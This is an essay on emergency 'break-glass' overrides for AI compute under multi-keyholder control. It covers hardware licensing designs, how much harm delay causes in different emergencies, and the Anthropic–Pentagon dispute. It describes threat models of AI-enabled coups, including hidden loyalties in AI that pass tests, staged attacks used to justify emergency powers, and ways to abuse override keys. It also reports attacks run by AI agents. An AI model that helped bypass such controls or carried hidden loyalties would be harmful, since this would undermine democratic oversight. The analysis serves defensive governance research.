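# Emergency overrides for AI compute under shared control: the cost of delay and the risk of abuse

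## What is an emergency override for AI compute?

An emergency override for AI compute, also called a "break-glass" procedure by engineers, lets a government run AI work on specialised hardware without the approvals that the work would normally need. Compute here means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. An override makes sense only if compute is under shared control, so that nobody can use very large amounts of it alone. Under proposals for shared control, such use would first have to be approved by independent keyholders, who are people or bodies with the power to give cryptographic or legal approval. The usual rule is k-of-n approval, in which work is permitted once any k of the n keyholders approve it. As far as public sources show, nobody operates such a system for AI compute today, and it exists only in research papers and policy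 proposals.

Shared control that slows down a would-be dictator may also delay a government's urgent and legitimate work, such as responding to a cyberattack, a war or a flood. An override can avoid that delay, but it also creates a way around the protection that shared control provides.

### Why share control of compute at all?

These proposals respond to the fear of a power grab, in which someone, possibly a leader already in office, takes or keeps state power by unlawful or illegitimate means. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how AI could help. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to process paperwork, and any of these people may stall, leak or refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt.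 The paper attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their work.

Davidson and his co-authors see several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey the head of state. The chief of an AI company could hide a loyalty in systems that then pass every security test. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI best at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Compute matters most directly in this last case, because whoever controls a large data centre can run many copies of a capable system at once, and each copy does work that would otherwise need a person who might object.

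The argument applies only to AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The authors, writing in April 2025, considered such AI far beyond the systems of that time. The first two routes also require armies and ministries to put such systems into service. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, as the report recommends, but the authors doubt that this would hold up well under pressure. They worry particularly about crises, because war could rush military AI into use and disasters could prompt heads of state to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight.

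Their remedies divide authority among more people. For instance, several people would have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. They do not propose keyholders for compute. That idea comes from a separate literature, whose standard reference is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper explains that hardware is a convenient place to put a control because chips are physical objects, large data centres draw a lot of power, and the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a handful of firms, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. One mechanism it describes would divide the "start switch" for very large AI jobs among regulators, independent auditors or an international body, who would hold votes and vetoes.

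Sastry and his co-authors call shared control speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They also point out that while it stops a lone actor, it gives a great deal of power to everyone with a veto. Their main concern was risky training runs. To guard against a power grab, shared control would also have to cover the running of existing models, because a president who already has a capable model doesn't need to train another.

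### How a five-of-nine system would work

Suppose a country gives keys to nine bodies, including the defence ministry, an AI regulator, a court, an independent auditor and legislative committees led by different parties, and requires any five to agree. No published proposal has exactly this membership, but two hardware designs could enforce such a rule. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, and everything going in or out would have to pass through it.

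The operator of a data centre starts the process by sending the keyholders a request that states which chips it wants to use, for how long and for what. In Petrie's design, each security block on the chips adds a random number that it generates and will use only once. The permission will be valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old permission.

The keyholders then decide whether to approve the request. Each one who agrees signs it with a private key, a secret number that produces signatures nobody else can forge. This is the slow step because people have to make a judgement. The keyholders must also know enough about the job to assess it, but the details may be commercially sensitive, a problem Sastry and colleagues raise for training runs. In a war, the details may also be military secrets.

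The system issues an operating licence once it has the fifth signature. The licence is a signed and usually time-limited permission that a chip or data centre needs to run a given kind of work. The chip carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares this to Secure Boot, a personal computer feature that checks a signature on the machine's basic software before starting up.

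A valid licence adds to a usage allowance inside each security block. Each authorised operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the small piece of chip logic it controls. If enough blocks halt, the chip becomes useless. To keep using it, the operator needs a new licence, which requires five keyholders to agree. Permission is made to run out because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an "off" signal. Petrie and colleagues note that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to switch a chip off from a distance.

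The allowance starts at zero each time a chip powers on, so a data centre that lost electricity during an attack would come back locked. A broken network connection would also stop new licences from arriving. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences make the system more robust, but they also give anyone who has seized a data centre more time before the chips stop.

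Neither design settles who the keyholders should be. Petrie recommends a quorum of signers mainly to guard against theft of the signing key, and treats the choice of authoriser as out of scope. Petrie and colleagues mention licences from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them.

### Which parts exist

Many of the parts an emergency override would need are already in commercial use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 AI chip has identity keys fused in at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and a way of proving its configuration to an outside party. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, points out that most modern phones have hardware that accepts only approved system software and can make a stolen phone useless to the thief. Cloud companies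 routinely suspend customers' accounts. The bluntest control, cutting the power to a data center, needs no cryptography.

The lock that would tie these parts together does not exist. Security blocks and guarantee processors exist only as designs. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari rates cryptographic control of training runs by several parties as "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings. It has no prototype, and the open questions include what to do when a signatory fails to respond and how much delay the approvals would add. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, leaves multiparty control to the third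 phase of a longer plan because the hardware is still under development.

A cruder version could come sooner. A law could forbid data centre operators from starting certain jobs without five signatures, and rely on the operators' own software and staff to enforce this. The system would depend on each operator's willingness to comply, and a government that controlled the operator could skip the check.

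Designers have given far more thought to blocking AI work than to permitting it quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them include kill switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three include licences that chips check offline. None of the paper's fifteen categories of measures for controlled facilities is an emergency override.

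### Three forms of override

The mildest form of override lowers the number of signatures required in a declared emergency, perhaps from five to two. The closest parallel in the hardware literature is a scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) for updating the rules that chips enforce. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign any new set of rules. But the rules expire, for example after three months, and if the approvers cannot agree on replacements, a majority of them or even a single one can extend the current set. Otherwise any one approver could extract concessions from the others by refusing to sign.

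That scheme gives only limited support for an emergency threshold, because Aarne and Petrie lower the bar for continuing something everyone has already accepted, while an override would lower it for something new. They also found a way to abuse their scheme. After all the approvers had agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using those in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect the change. An emergency threshold of two carries a similar risk, since two keyholders could license work without the other seven knowing.

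A separate government key goes further, because the president or minister who holds it can authorise a licence alone. This is the fastest form, because nobody else has to be awake, reachable or persuaded. But a thief who copies this one key can issue unlimited licences, a weakness that a quorum removes. Petrie's design hardwires the public keys into the chip so that nobody can change them later. If the government's key were among them, officials would have to decide on the override before manufacture, and no later legislature could remove it from those chips. If the quorum were instead enforced at the facility that issues licences, engineers could add or remove the override there, which would make it more flexible but easier to tamper with.

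The remaining form needs no special key. It is a law that lets the government order a data centre to run a job, even if the keyholders object, and punishes refusal. Where software and staff enforce the approval rule, the order could work immediately. Where the chips themselves check for five signatures, ordering the operator achieves nothing. The government would have to compel the keyholders to sign, and some of them might be judges or be in another country. This form is the slowest in an emergency because the people who receive the order can ask for it in writing, challenge it in court or refuse to obey. For the same reason, it preserves some of the human reluctance that Forethought warns about losing, at least for as long as people run the data centres.

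### Stopping and starting

An emergency stop is a power to halt AI work quickly, the opposite of an override, which starts work or keeps it going. The two are easy to confuse, partly because writers on AI safety often use "override" for a human overruling a machine. Critch and Krueger (2020) use it in that sense in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* when they discuss a committee in charge of a powerful AI system. They argue that such a committee could authorise commands in various ways, and that no single voting rule need suit every case. For example, some systems might require every stakeholder to agree to a shutdown, while others might let any one stakeholder order it.

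One argument for making AI jobs easier to stop than to start is that a mistaken stop is easier to reverse. Suppose nine keyholders share control, and any five can start a job. If one keyholder halts a job for a bad reason, the work loses time, but five can start it again. If one keyholder could also start a job alone, a bad decision might lead to a break-in at a military network or a dangerous model that someone has already copied elsewhere, and no vote could undo either. The power to stop also attracts different people than the power to start, because it can't be used to run a surveillance campaign. Finally, if any of the nine can start a job, the system is only as trustworthy as the worst of them, whereas if any of them can stop one, a single honest keyholder who is paying attention is enough to halt a dangerous job.

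A rule that anyone may stop a shared system suits a new training run much better than an AI service that keeps hospitals or power stations running, where a sudden halt could do as much damage as an attack. Critch and Krueger worry that stakeholders might shut a shared system down so often that it stops being worth sharing. They also warn that once a society depends on an AI system, a malicious actor could abuse the power to threaten its shutdown. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar risk between states, in which a country that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign updates for everyone else's.

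### One key, two uses

Suppose that attackers begin shutting down a country's power grid at two in the morning. An AI system could search the grid's control software for the flaws they are exploiting and write repairs, but it needs ten thousand chips, and only three of the nine keyholders are answering their phones. The president uses the government key. The chips are running within minutes, and some areas that would have lost power keep it.

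The emergency could also be staged. In a scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI carries out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. People blame a foreign power, and the head of state uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Without anyone else's consent, such a president could use the same key, give the same reason, and have the chips search for flaws in the army's command network in order to take control of it.

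The hardware cannot distinguish these cases because the signature is valid in both. As Aarne and Petrie observe of malicious use in general, the harm often comes from what people do with the results of a computation, not from the computation itself. Looking for flaws to repair is nearly the same work as looking for flaws to exploit, until the last step. Keyholders might notice the difference if they asked what the job was for, but the override exists so that the president does not have to wait for them.

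## Which emergencies cannot wait for keyholders?

An emergency override is useful only if waiting for keyholders would do real harm, and emergencies differ in how soon help must arrive. A missile can land minutes after launch, while an epidemic builds over weeks. The need for an override also depends on what the AI would be doing, because many of the systems that would help most are already running when an emergency begins and need no new approval.

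### How harm grows with delay

The cost of delay is the harm that results when legitimate emergency work starts later than it could have. Let D(t) be the harm from starting t hours late. If keyholders would take k hours to approve a job and an override would take o hours, the override prevents D(k) − D(o) of harm. That amount depends on the shape of the curve D(t).

In some emergencies, the harm from delay stays near zero until a deadline and then jumps to its full height. Help that arrives just before the deadline is as good as instant help, and later help is useless. An override therefore helps only if the deadline falls between o and k, so that the override meets it and the keyholders would miss it.

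Other emergencies cause steady losses from the first minute. Suppose attackers disable one electricity substation an hour, and AI could stop them as soon as it started. Waiting six hours for signatures would let them disable six substations, and an override that took ten minutes would save nearly all of those.

A curve can also stay near zero for days or weeks before it climbs, usually because something else is holding up the work. If a laboratory can't test a new drug until next month, it hardly matters whether AI designs the drug today or in a few days.

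| Emergency | Help must arrive within | AI work that would help | Approval during the emergency | Inference or training | Cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile attack | Seconds to minutes | Tracking missiles, assigning interceptors | None if the system is already running | Inference | Cliff |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Minutes to hours | Cutting off intruders; finding and repairing flaws | None for the first; perhaps for a large search for flaws | Inference | Steady loss |
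| Natural disaster | Hours to days | Forecasting, mapping damage | Usually none, unless the chips lose power | Inference | Steady loss until the disaster strikes |
| Epidemic | Days to weeks | Searching for drugs, modelling spread | Yes, for large new projects | Mostly inference, some training | Flat start |
| Prolonged war | Months | Analysing intelligence, identifying targets | Renewal for running systems; approval for new ones | Both | Flat start for new work |

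Every entry in the last column is a judgement. Researchers have timed attacks and reviews, but no published study appears to measure how much harm results from starting the AI work itself an hour or a day late.

### Running systems and new work

Under the licensing designs described earlier, a system in service already has its operating licence, so its operator needs the keyholders during an emergency only if the licence expires. The days-long licences that Petrie suggests would outlast a missile attack and most storms, if keyholders renew them well before they expire. The main exception is a power cut, after which the system would need approval again.

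Distinguishing inference from training removes more of the apparent conflict. Inference means running an existing model, while training makes a new model or changes an old one. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a run started in response to an attack would finish long after the attack was over. An override for the fastest emergencies therefore does not need to cover large training runs. But excluding them would not make the override safe, since a power grab could rely on existing models.

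The remaining cases are large-scale inference that nobody approved beforehand and a sudden need for far more chips than the existing licence allows. The 2 a.m. attack on the power grid, with its ten thousand chips, was an example.

### Missile attack

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a short-range rocket may take less than a minute. In that time, defenders must detect the launch, work out where the missile is heading, tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors. AI could help with all of this, but its help would be useless once it was too late to intercept the missile.

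Missile attack is a weak argument for an override, because any software that helps must already be in service. Engineers have to connect it to radars and interceptors and test it long before anyone fires a missile. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, using the missile battery's own computers, so nobody has to start a job in a distant data centre. Missile attack is still an obvious example to raise against outside limits on military AI, and the Pentagon put a version of it to the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

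Even if a model in a data centre could help stop a missile, the override would probably miss the deadline too. A president who took five minutes to authorise it would use up a sixth of an intercontinental missile's flight, and staff would still have to load the model and feed it radar data. There is little public evidence that large models in data centres guided interceptors in 2025 or 2026. If armies come to depend on such models, keyholders will need to make sure that a licence never lapses while the system is on watch.

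### Cyberattack on infrastructure

Cyberattacks are a harder case, because intruders can now act faster than a committee can and some of the useful work would be new. Security companies track "breakout time", the time between an intruder entering a network and first moving to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, found that the fastest attackers went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before. Both companies sell defences against such attacks, and the fastest cases are not typical.

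Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an AI-assisted attack on an unnamed internet provider. The intrusion involved CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for authorised security testing. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruders were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes they had planted remote-control scripts on three more servers. When they couldn't connect directly to the outside, they built a relay inside the network within minutes.

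Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI divided the work. The company has seen similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, including at a government body and a national rail operator, as ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports. Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

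Five keyholders would struggle to assemble and decide within 29 minutes, and a president whom aides have to wake and brief might not manage it either. The first response therefore has to come from software that is already monitoring the network and can cut off an intruder without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* quotes an executive of the security company ReliaQuest, who says that defenders using AI agents contain an attack in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours by hand. ReliaQuest sells this kind of product, but even if the true gap is much smaller, it is a reason to have the software running before an attack, which requires no emergency override.

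Defenders also take far longer to notice an attack than keyholders are likely to take to respond. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders in the cases Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. An hour spent collecting signatures is short by comparison, but it still matters if the attackers realise they have been found and start doing damage at once.

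The work most likely to need fresh approval comes after defenders have first contained the attack. They may want to search a huge amount of control software for the flaws the attackers used, and write repairs before anyone exploits the same flaws elsewhere. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. If keyholders took a day to approve the search, they would use up that entire window, while an hour would use about 4% of it. The case for an override is strongest here if keyholders are slow, but much weaker if they are on call.

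None of these figures measures how much damage help would have prevented by arriving an hour earlier, and most concern stolen data rather than failed power stations. Sabotage of physical equipment can take much longer to prepare. The hackers who cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the utilities' networks for months.

Rules about who may change a system can block one step of an attack even when the rest succeeds. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which a human attacker set the objectives and AI agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks. The agents seized administrators' credentials and cloud access keys, but when the attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the victim's cloud systems, controls on changes to those files blocked the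 attempt. Unit 42 recommends that several people review every such change. The attacker also used stolen keys to run the victim's own AI services, and a government's override key would be an attractive target for similar thieves.

### Natural disaster

Before a hurricane or flood, the most valuable AI work is forecasting, which runs on a regular schedule whether or not there is an emergency. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. AI forecasting models need little compute once trained. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. Rules for very large uses of compute would not need to cover a job that small.

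Each hour without a good forecast leaves people less time to evacuate, so the harm from delay grows steadily until the storm arrives and the forecast is no longer useful. Forecasting is therefore urgent, but it doesn't have to wait for keyholders. After the storm, AI can compare satellite images to show rescuers which roads and buildings are gone. This is also inference, and a disaster agency can set it up and license it in advance.

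A storm could still create a licensing problem by cutting off power and communications at the data centre. Forecasters can avoid this by running their models in another region. Hospitals or emergency services that depend on local machines would need Petrie's fallback of satellite links or hand-carried licences.

### Epidemic

Epidemics provide the best record of how quickly experts can review requests for compute in a crisis. In 2020 the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers free time on supercomputers and cloud systems. According to *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), the organisers' own account, IBM and others began discussing the idea on 11 and 12 March. The White House backed it on 17 March, and the consortium launched on 22 March. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later. The US National Science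 Foundation counted 50 active projects by 15 May.

At the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, reviewers first judged whether a proposal was scientifically worthwhile, and a second committee then matched it to a machine. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, expert committees met every day at 11 a.m., and approved projects received allocations by that afternoon and could start computing as early as the next morning. NERSC, a US government computing centre, reports a turnaround of one to two days. Researchers then had to sign up with the host site, which typically took another day or two. The review was more than a formality, since by 1 July the Consortium had approved 78 of the more than 148 proposals it had received, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020).

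The organisers could move this fast because they borrowed an application system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. They also had members sign up to a statement of intent instead of formal legal agreements. In return, the organisers had to restrict the work to open, publishable research.

The Consortium's reviewers are only partly comparable to keyholders. They asked whether a project would be useful, while keyholders would also have to consider whether it was dangerous, perhaps without seeing all the details, and whether the applicant was planning a coup. But the reviewers met once a day, and keyholders with a duty rota could respond at any hour. The record shows that a panel can review unfamiliar work within a day or so, but not how long a disputed security decision would take.

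A day's wait probably did little harm to most of these projects. Much of the work was conventional simulation, though some teams added AI. *Pandemic drugs at pandemic speed* describes a project that used machine learning to generate possible drug molecules and physics simulations to test them against four of the virus's proteins. Such molecules still need laboratory and clinical tests, which take far longer than the review did. The organisers call the Consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed", and say that projects closest to patients did worst. Faster permission would not have solved the problems they suggest held these teams back, which were less experience with supercomputers, difficulty getting patient data and a lack of links to front-line medicine.

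This is why epidemics appear under "flat start", but the start isn't always flat. If infections double every three days, a week's delay to a measure that stops the spread leaves about five times as many people infected. If such a measure were waiting only for an AI result, each day of review would lead to many more infections. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened in 2020.

### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

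The Consortium led to a US plan for a permanent version. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a coalition of government, university, non-profit and company computing centres that would make their machines available in a crisis, much as civilian ships and aircraft can support the military. A programme office would write the criteria for activating the Reserve in foreseeable crises, and a separate federal body would oversee activation. If a crisis fitted none of the criteria, the office would have to ask the oversight body to act. To respond quickly, the Reserve would rely on agreements made in advance, staff ready to handle requests, and at least one exercise a year.

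The blueprint also covers how to find free machines, which an override can't do. The Consortium had delayed other research by diverting supercomputers from it. The Council therefore recommended 20% extra capacity, which the owners would use for their normal work between emergencies. It estimated the cost at 20% of an agency's yearly investment in computing resources, plus about $4 million a year for the office and a shared software platform. Without spare chips, a president with an override key would have to interrupt someone else's work, and staff would still need time to load data and set up the job.

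Progress has been slow. The Reserve was not yet operating in August 2024, when 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, met to discuss how it would respond to a natural gas leak and a volcanic eruption. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) concludes that a lack of legal authority would be a major obstacle to agencies taking part, and that governments should resolve this before a crisis. The volcano scenario began a week after the eruption, so it did not test whether the Reserve could help in the first hours. The federal computing research programme NITRD now describes a pilot office that aims for "pre-approved access protocols". The latest activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025.

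The plan was for scientific and disaster computing, not for preventing a power grab. But its designers faced a similar need for speed, so they prepared in advance while still requiring a second body to approve activation.

### Prolonged war

In a long war, losing a system already in use may be more dangerous than waiting for a new one. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that by March 2026 AI was helping US forces identify potential targets in the war on Iran, which relied on inference from a system already in service. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during an operation and leave soldiers at risk. When the president ordered the government to stop using that supplier's AI, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

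A unit that depends on such a system could suddenly lose it when the licence expires. Keyholders would have time to prevent this, because they could consider a renewal weeks in advance. The armed forces would also want new work done during the war, such as training models to recognise an enemy's new drones. Collecting the data, training the model and testing it would take weeks or months, so a few days of review at the beginning would usually add little delay, especially if the keyholders reviewed the request while the engineers were preparing.

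If the keyholders still refused after weeks of discussion, an override would let the government overrule them, which is a much larger power than being able to act while they are asleep.

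## What did the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute show?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, is the nearest real case of a government fearing that it would need outside permission during an attack. It began in late 2025 over two contract clauses, and by September 2026 two federal courts had reached opposite results. The case shows how officials reacted to something they regarded as a veto, and how judges reacted when officials said there was no time for the usual procedure. No attack took place, so the case doesn't show how much harm a delay would have caused.

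American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of the two lawsuits, the Pentagon saw no security risk in these limits at the time. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

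That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predated what AI can now do with people's data. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, and that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use AI within the law.

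### The missile question

In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a hypothetical missile attack. According to Albergotti (2026), *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the weapon as an intercontinental missile and cites a defence official who paraphrased the answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

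Anthropic calls this account "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception.

Michael gave the fullest official version on the record in a declaration he filed in court in March 2026. He wrote that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to "call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic offered a written exception for missile defence and suggested a phone call for cases not covered in writing, but no public evidence confirms that it did.

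The Pentagon's objection went beyond missile defence, where a phone call would come too late. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Under a list of banned uses with exceptions, a commander has to work out whether a task is banned, then whether an exception covers it, and possibly whom to ask if the answer is unclear. The list also covers only the emergencies its drafters foresaw.

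A second episode worsened the dispute. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defence contractor that supplied Claude to the military, how Claude had been used in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. Keyholders would routinely have to ask what a job was for, and a government at war might also take their questions as disapproval.

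### Compulsion and exclusion

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (now titled Secretary of War), gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened either to force Anthropic to supply Claude or to ban the government from using it.

The threat to compel Anthropic rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry to meet national defence needs. Hegseth warned that he might use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without restrictions. This would have been close to an override by legal order. Experts disagreed about whether the Act allowed this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Albergotti suggested that Anthropic might argue in court that the situation did not justify using the Act, or that the Act did not apply to software. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic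 instead, so the courts never had to decide whether he could use the Act this way.

President Trump announced the break on social media on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws.

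The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of worries in 2010 about hacked and counterfeit parts. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The secretary does not have to warn the supplier, but must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain that finding to Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

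The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls rarely used. The law normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes it. But an agency that finds an urgent national security interest can exclude the supplier first and give notice afterwards, and Hegseth used this shortened procedure.

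Section 4713 is therefore the part of the dispute that most resembles an emergency override. The missile attack was hypothetical, but under Section 4713 a senior official skipped a normal check by declaring the matter urgent. Anthropic complains that he did so "in a single conclusory sentence", according to the news site Bot Mutiny's report on the company's petition, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

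### The "operational veto"

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth had already publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

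Anthropic did not have a veto in the usual sense, which is a power to stop a particular action when someone proposes it, because it fixed its terms in advance and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It could only complain of a breach later or decline to supply the next version. But for a commander who obeys the contract, the terms may not differ much from a veto, since an outsider has still decided that the operation can't use Claude.

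Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses, the armed forces cannot be certain what will work when they need it.

### Two courts, two answers on urgency

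Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under section 4713 to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Judge Rita Lin heard the rest of the case in San Francisco. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
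| --- | --- | --- |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Risk covered, as the court read the law | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Was there time to give notice first? | Yes, the government showed no urgency | No, the need for speed justified notice afterwards |
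| Effect of procedural errors | Not harmless | Any error in giving notice was harmless |
| Retaliation for criticism? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin started from the rule that the government must normally give notice before taking away something a person or company has a right to, except in a genuine emergency. For instance, officials can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning so that the group can't move it first. Lin found no comparable emergency here. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude before using it and chose when to install a new one, so any worry about future versions could wait for a hearing. Secrecy was no obstacle either, since the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

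She also found that notice would have been useful. The main danger described in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no means of doing so, and the government stopped relying on the claim once the case was in court.

Other facts made Judge Lin of the Northern District of California doubt that the stated reason was the real one. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation and called his decision final. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

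Anthropic also called it inconsistent for the Pentagon to demand up to six more months of service from a company that it considered too dangerous for its contractors to use, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The danger may still have been real, because suddenly removing software from an army at war is risky too. But if Claude could safely stay in military systems for six months, it is hard to see why the Pentagon had no time to send Anthropic a letter and read its reply.

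The appeals court gave much more weight to the war. In April it had refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. It thought that having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict would be worse than financial harm to one company. At the May hearing, both judges who later formed the majority worried that AI models are unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

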